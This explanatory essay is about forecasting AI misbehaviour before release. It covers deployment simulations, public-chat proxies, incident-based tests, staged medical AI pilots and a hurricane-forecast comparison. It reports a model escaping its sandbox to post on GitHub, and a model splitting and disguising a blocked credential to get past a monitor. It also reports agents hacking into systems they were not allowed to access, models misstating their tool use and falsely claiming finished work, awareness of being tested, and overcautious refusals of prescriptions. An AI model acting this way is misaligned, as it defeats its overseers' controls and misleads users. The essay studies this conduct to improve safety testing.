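| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

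In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast.

The scoring rule gave common behaviours the most weight. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of q and the forecast was p, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

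q ln(q/p) − q + p

The penalty for invented facts is about 105 per 100,000 replies, because the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The penalty for extremist content is only 2.5, although that forecast was too low by a factor of about 3.5 (1.3 against an actual rate of 4.6). The result of the comparison therefore depended on a few common behaviours. Without calculator hacking, the simulation and the old rates would have scored almost the same.

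Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate is hard to improve on as a prediction. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the old rate must be a poor prediction wherever the rate changed a lot.

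OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would also correlate strongly with the actual rates, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

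The method can also find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have caught it before that release. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare disasters still need tests designed to find them.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful test

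A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed since the test, or because the test environment doesn't work like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Call the rate of misbehaviour in this run the rerun rate. Then

forecast / actual = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / actual)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and test environment, so the first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. The rerun and the real deployment share the model and the kind of conversation, so the second measures the effect of the environment. Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in deployment and 5 times in the rerun, and the forecast was 4. The test environment made the forecast too low by a factor of 4 and the old conversations by a factor of 1.25, so it was too low by a factor of 5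 overall. The two errors can also partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. Web searches and other tools are a harder problem because their results depend on a world that has changed since the original conversation.

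The age of the conversations may matter more when a new model changes what people use it for, which happened little between these releases. For the typical behaviour, rates also varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

For coding agents, the researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat its work on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to predict, so a second language model simulates the tools' responses. In one test, this second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. When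 the second model had none of these aids, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra still received fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Both models' counts come from simulated runs, and the card does not check them against Astra's later behaviour.

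### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in real use.

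The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of roughly three on average. In a direct comparison in the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which model misbehaves less.

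The forecasts were far worse for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. In an analysis that also included two older models, the forecast errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as those for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting, so a model has little opportunity in them to misreport its work on a long task.

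Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models that both tests covered, their ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But nobody outside those companies can compare either ranking with real conversations, and two proxy evaluations can agree because they share a fault. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly reflect common failings, such as weak handling of uncertainty, rather than the dangerous behaviour Petri was designed to find.

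### Tests built from real incidents

Replaying ordinary conversations won't reveal what a model does once it can work alone for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a model, which the company first let a limited number of employees use under monitoring. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub.

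In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this. The company withdrew access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

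OpenAI gave no numbers for the replay, and a safeguard built in response to certain incidents should do well on them. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence, but OpenAI gave no numbers for those either.

Astra's results show how narrow such tests can be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which agents face nearly impossible hacking problems and can cheat by attacking a machine they are not allowed to access. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI says it did not train Astra on such traps.

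The UK's AI Security Institute built a different test, based on real incidents in which models had attacked open-source projects. In it, Astra went after simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it could behave differently in a real one. Even so, a perfect score on a test based on one incident had not carried over to a test based on a similar incident.

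### Releasing in stages

OpenAI's limited access for employees was a small *staged release*, in which a strategy goes to more people, or gets more freedom, only after it has done well on a smaller scale. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a public example in Utah, where an AI system may write first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that doing so isn't an endorsement. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and that patients with severe acne go to a doctor.

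Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

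To move on, the system needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state.

These conditions would catch a bad system but could miss a slightly inadequate one. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run still has about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. In the last stage, if there are ten bad prescriptions that nobody reports, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the monthly sample includes none of them. Such mistakes usually do little harm in mild acne, which is a good reason to start there.

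Agreement with physicians is also a proxy. Patients want clearer skin without side effects, and a physician who reviews a prescription within a week can't yet know whether it worked.

An earlier Utah pilot uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Before the launch, the company's data showed that its system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

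Doctronic may not have measured agreement the same way both times, so the eight-point difference may not reflect only a transfer gap. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started its own review.

Doctronic's physicians also reviewed refusals, which most tests don't examine, and judged 31% of them overly cautious. The company can now adjust its system to approve more renewals, but it will then need to check the system again.

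Critics object to physicians gradually withdrawing from case review. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the prescription renewal pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considered the early reviews a meaningful safeguard, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Reviewing every case indefinitely would be safer for each patient, but it would use up much of the time the pilots are meant to save doctors.

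### Why hurricane forecasts can be so good

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has a much better record than any of these tests. In the company's own tests on past storms, its five-day forecasts of a storm's path were about as accurate as the three-and-a-half-day forecasts of the leading European system, which runs a physics-based simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season the model predicted storms' paths better than the main physics-based models.

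Forecasters can check their forecasts quickly and often. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, for up to five days ahead. A storm that lasts ten days therefore produces about 40 forecasts, and the five-day predictions in about 20 of them can be checked before the storm ends. Successive forecasts for one storm tend to share their errors, so these amount to fewer than 20 independent tests. But every season adds more storms, whereas OpenAI's study had four models to learn from.

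The center also scores its forecasts strictly. After each storm, it reconstructs the storm's path from all the available measurements, and it publishes its forecast errors every year. It compares them with the errors of a simple guess based on the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved from a similar position at that time of year. This guess serves as a baseline, like the previous model's rate in OpenAI's study, and modern forecasts easily beat it.

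Physics helps DeepMind's weather model indirectly. The model learns patterns from data, whereas older weather models solve the equations of air and heat. The company trained the version it released in 2025 on records of nearly 5,000 storms and on a reconstruction of decades of global weather, which scientists had made by combining observations with a physics-based model. Those records are still useful because storms follow the same physical laws today as they did in 1985, even though the oceans have warmed. Developers replace chatbots every few months, however, and measurements of an old model may not apply to the new one.

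Finally, a forecast of an AI model's misbehaviour can change the outcome, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't change the hurricane's course. A developer who sees an alarming figure may retrain the model or decide not to release it. The model that was tested then never reaches users, so nobody can check whether the forecast was right. Weather forecasters would face a similar difficulty if they predicted deaths instead of wind and position, because a good warning would lead people to leave the coast and the predicted deaths wouldn't happen.
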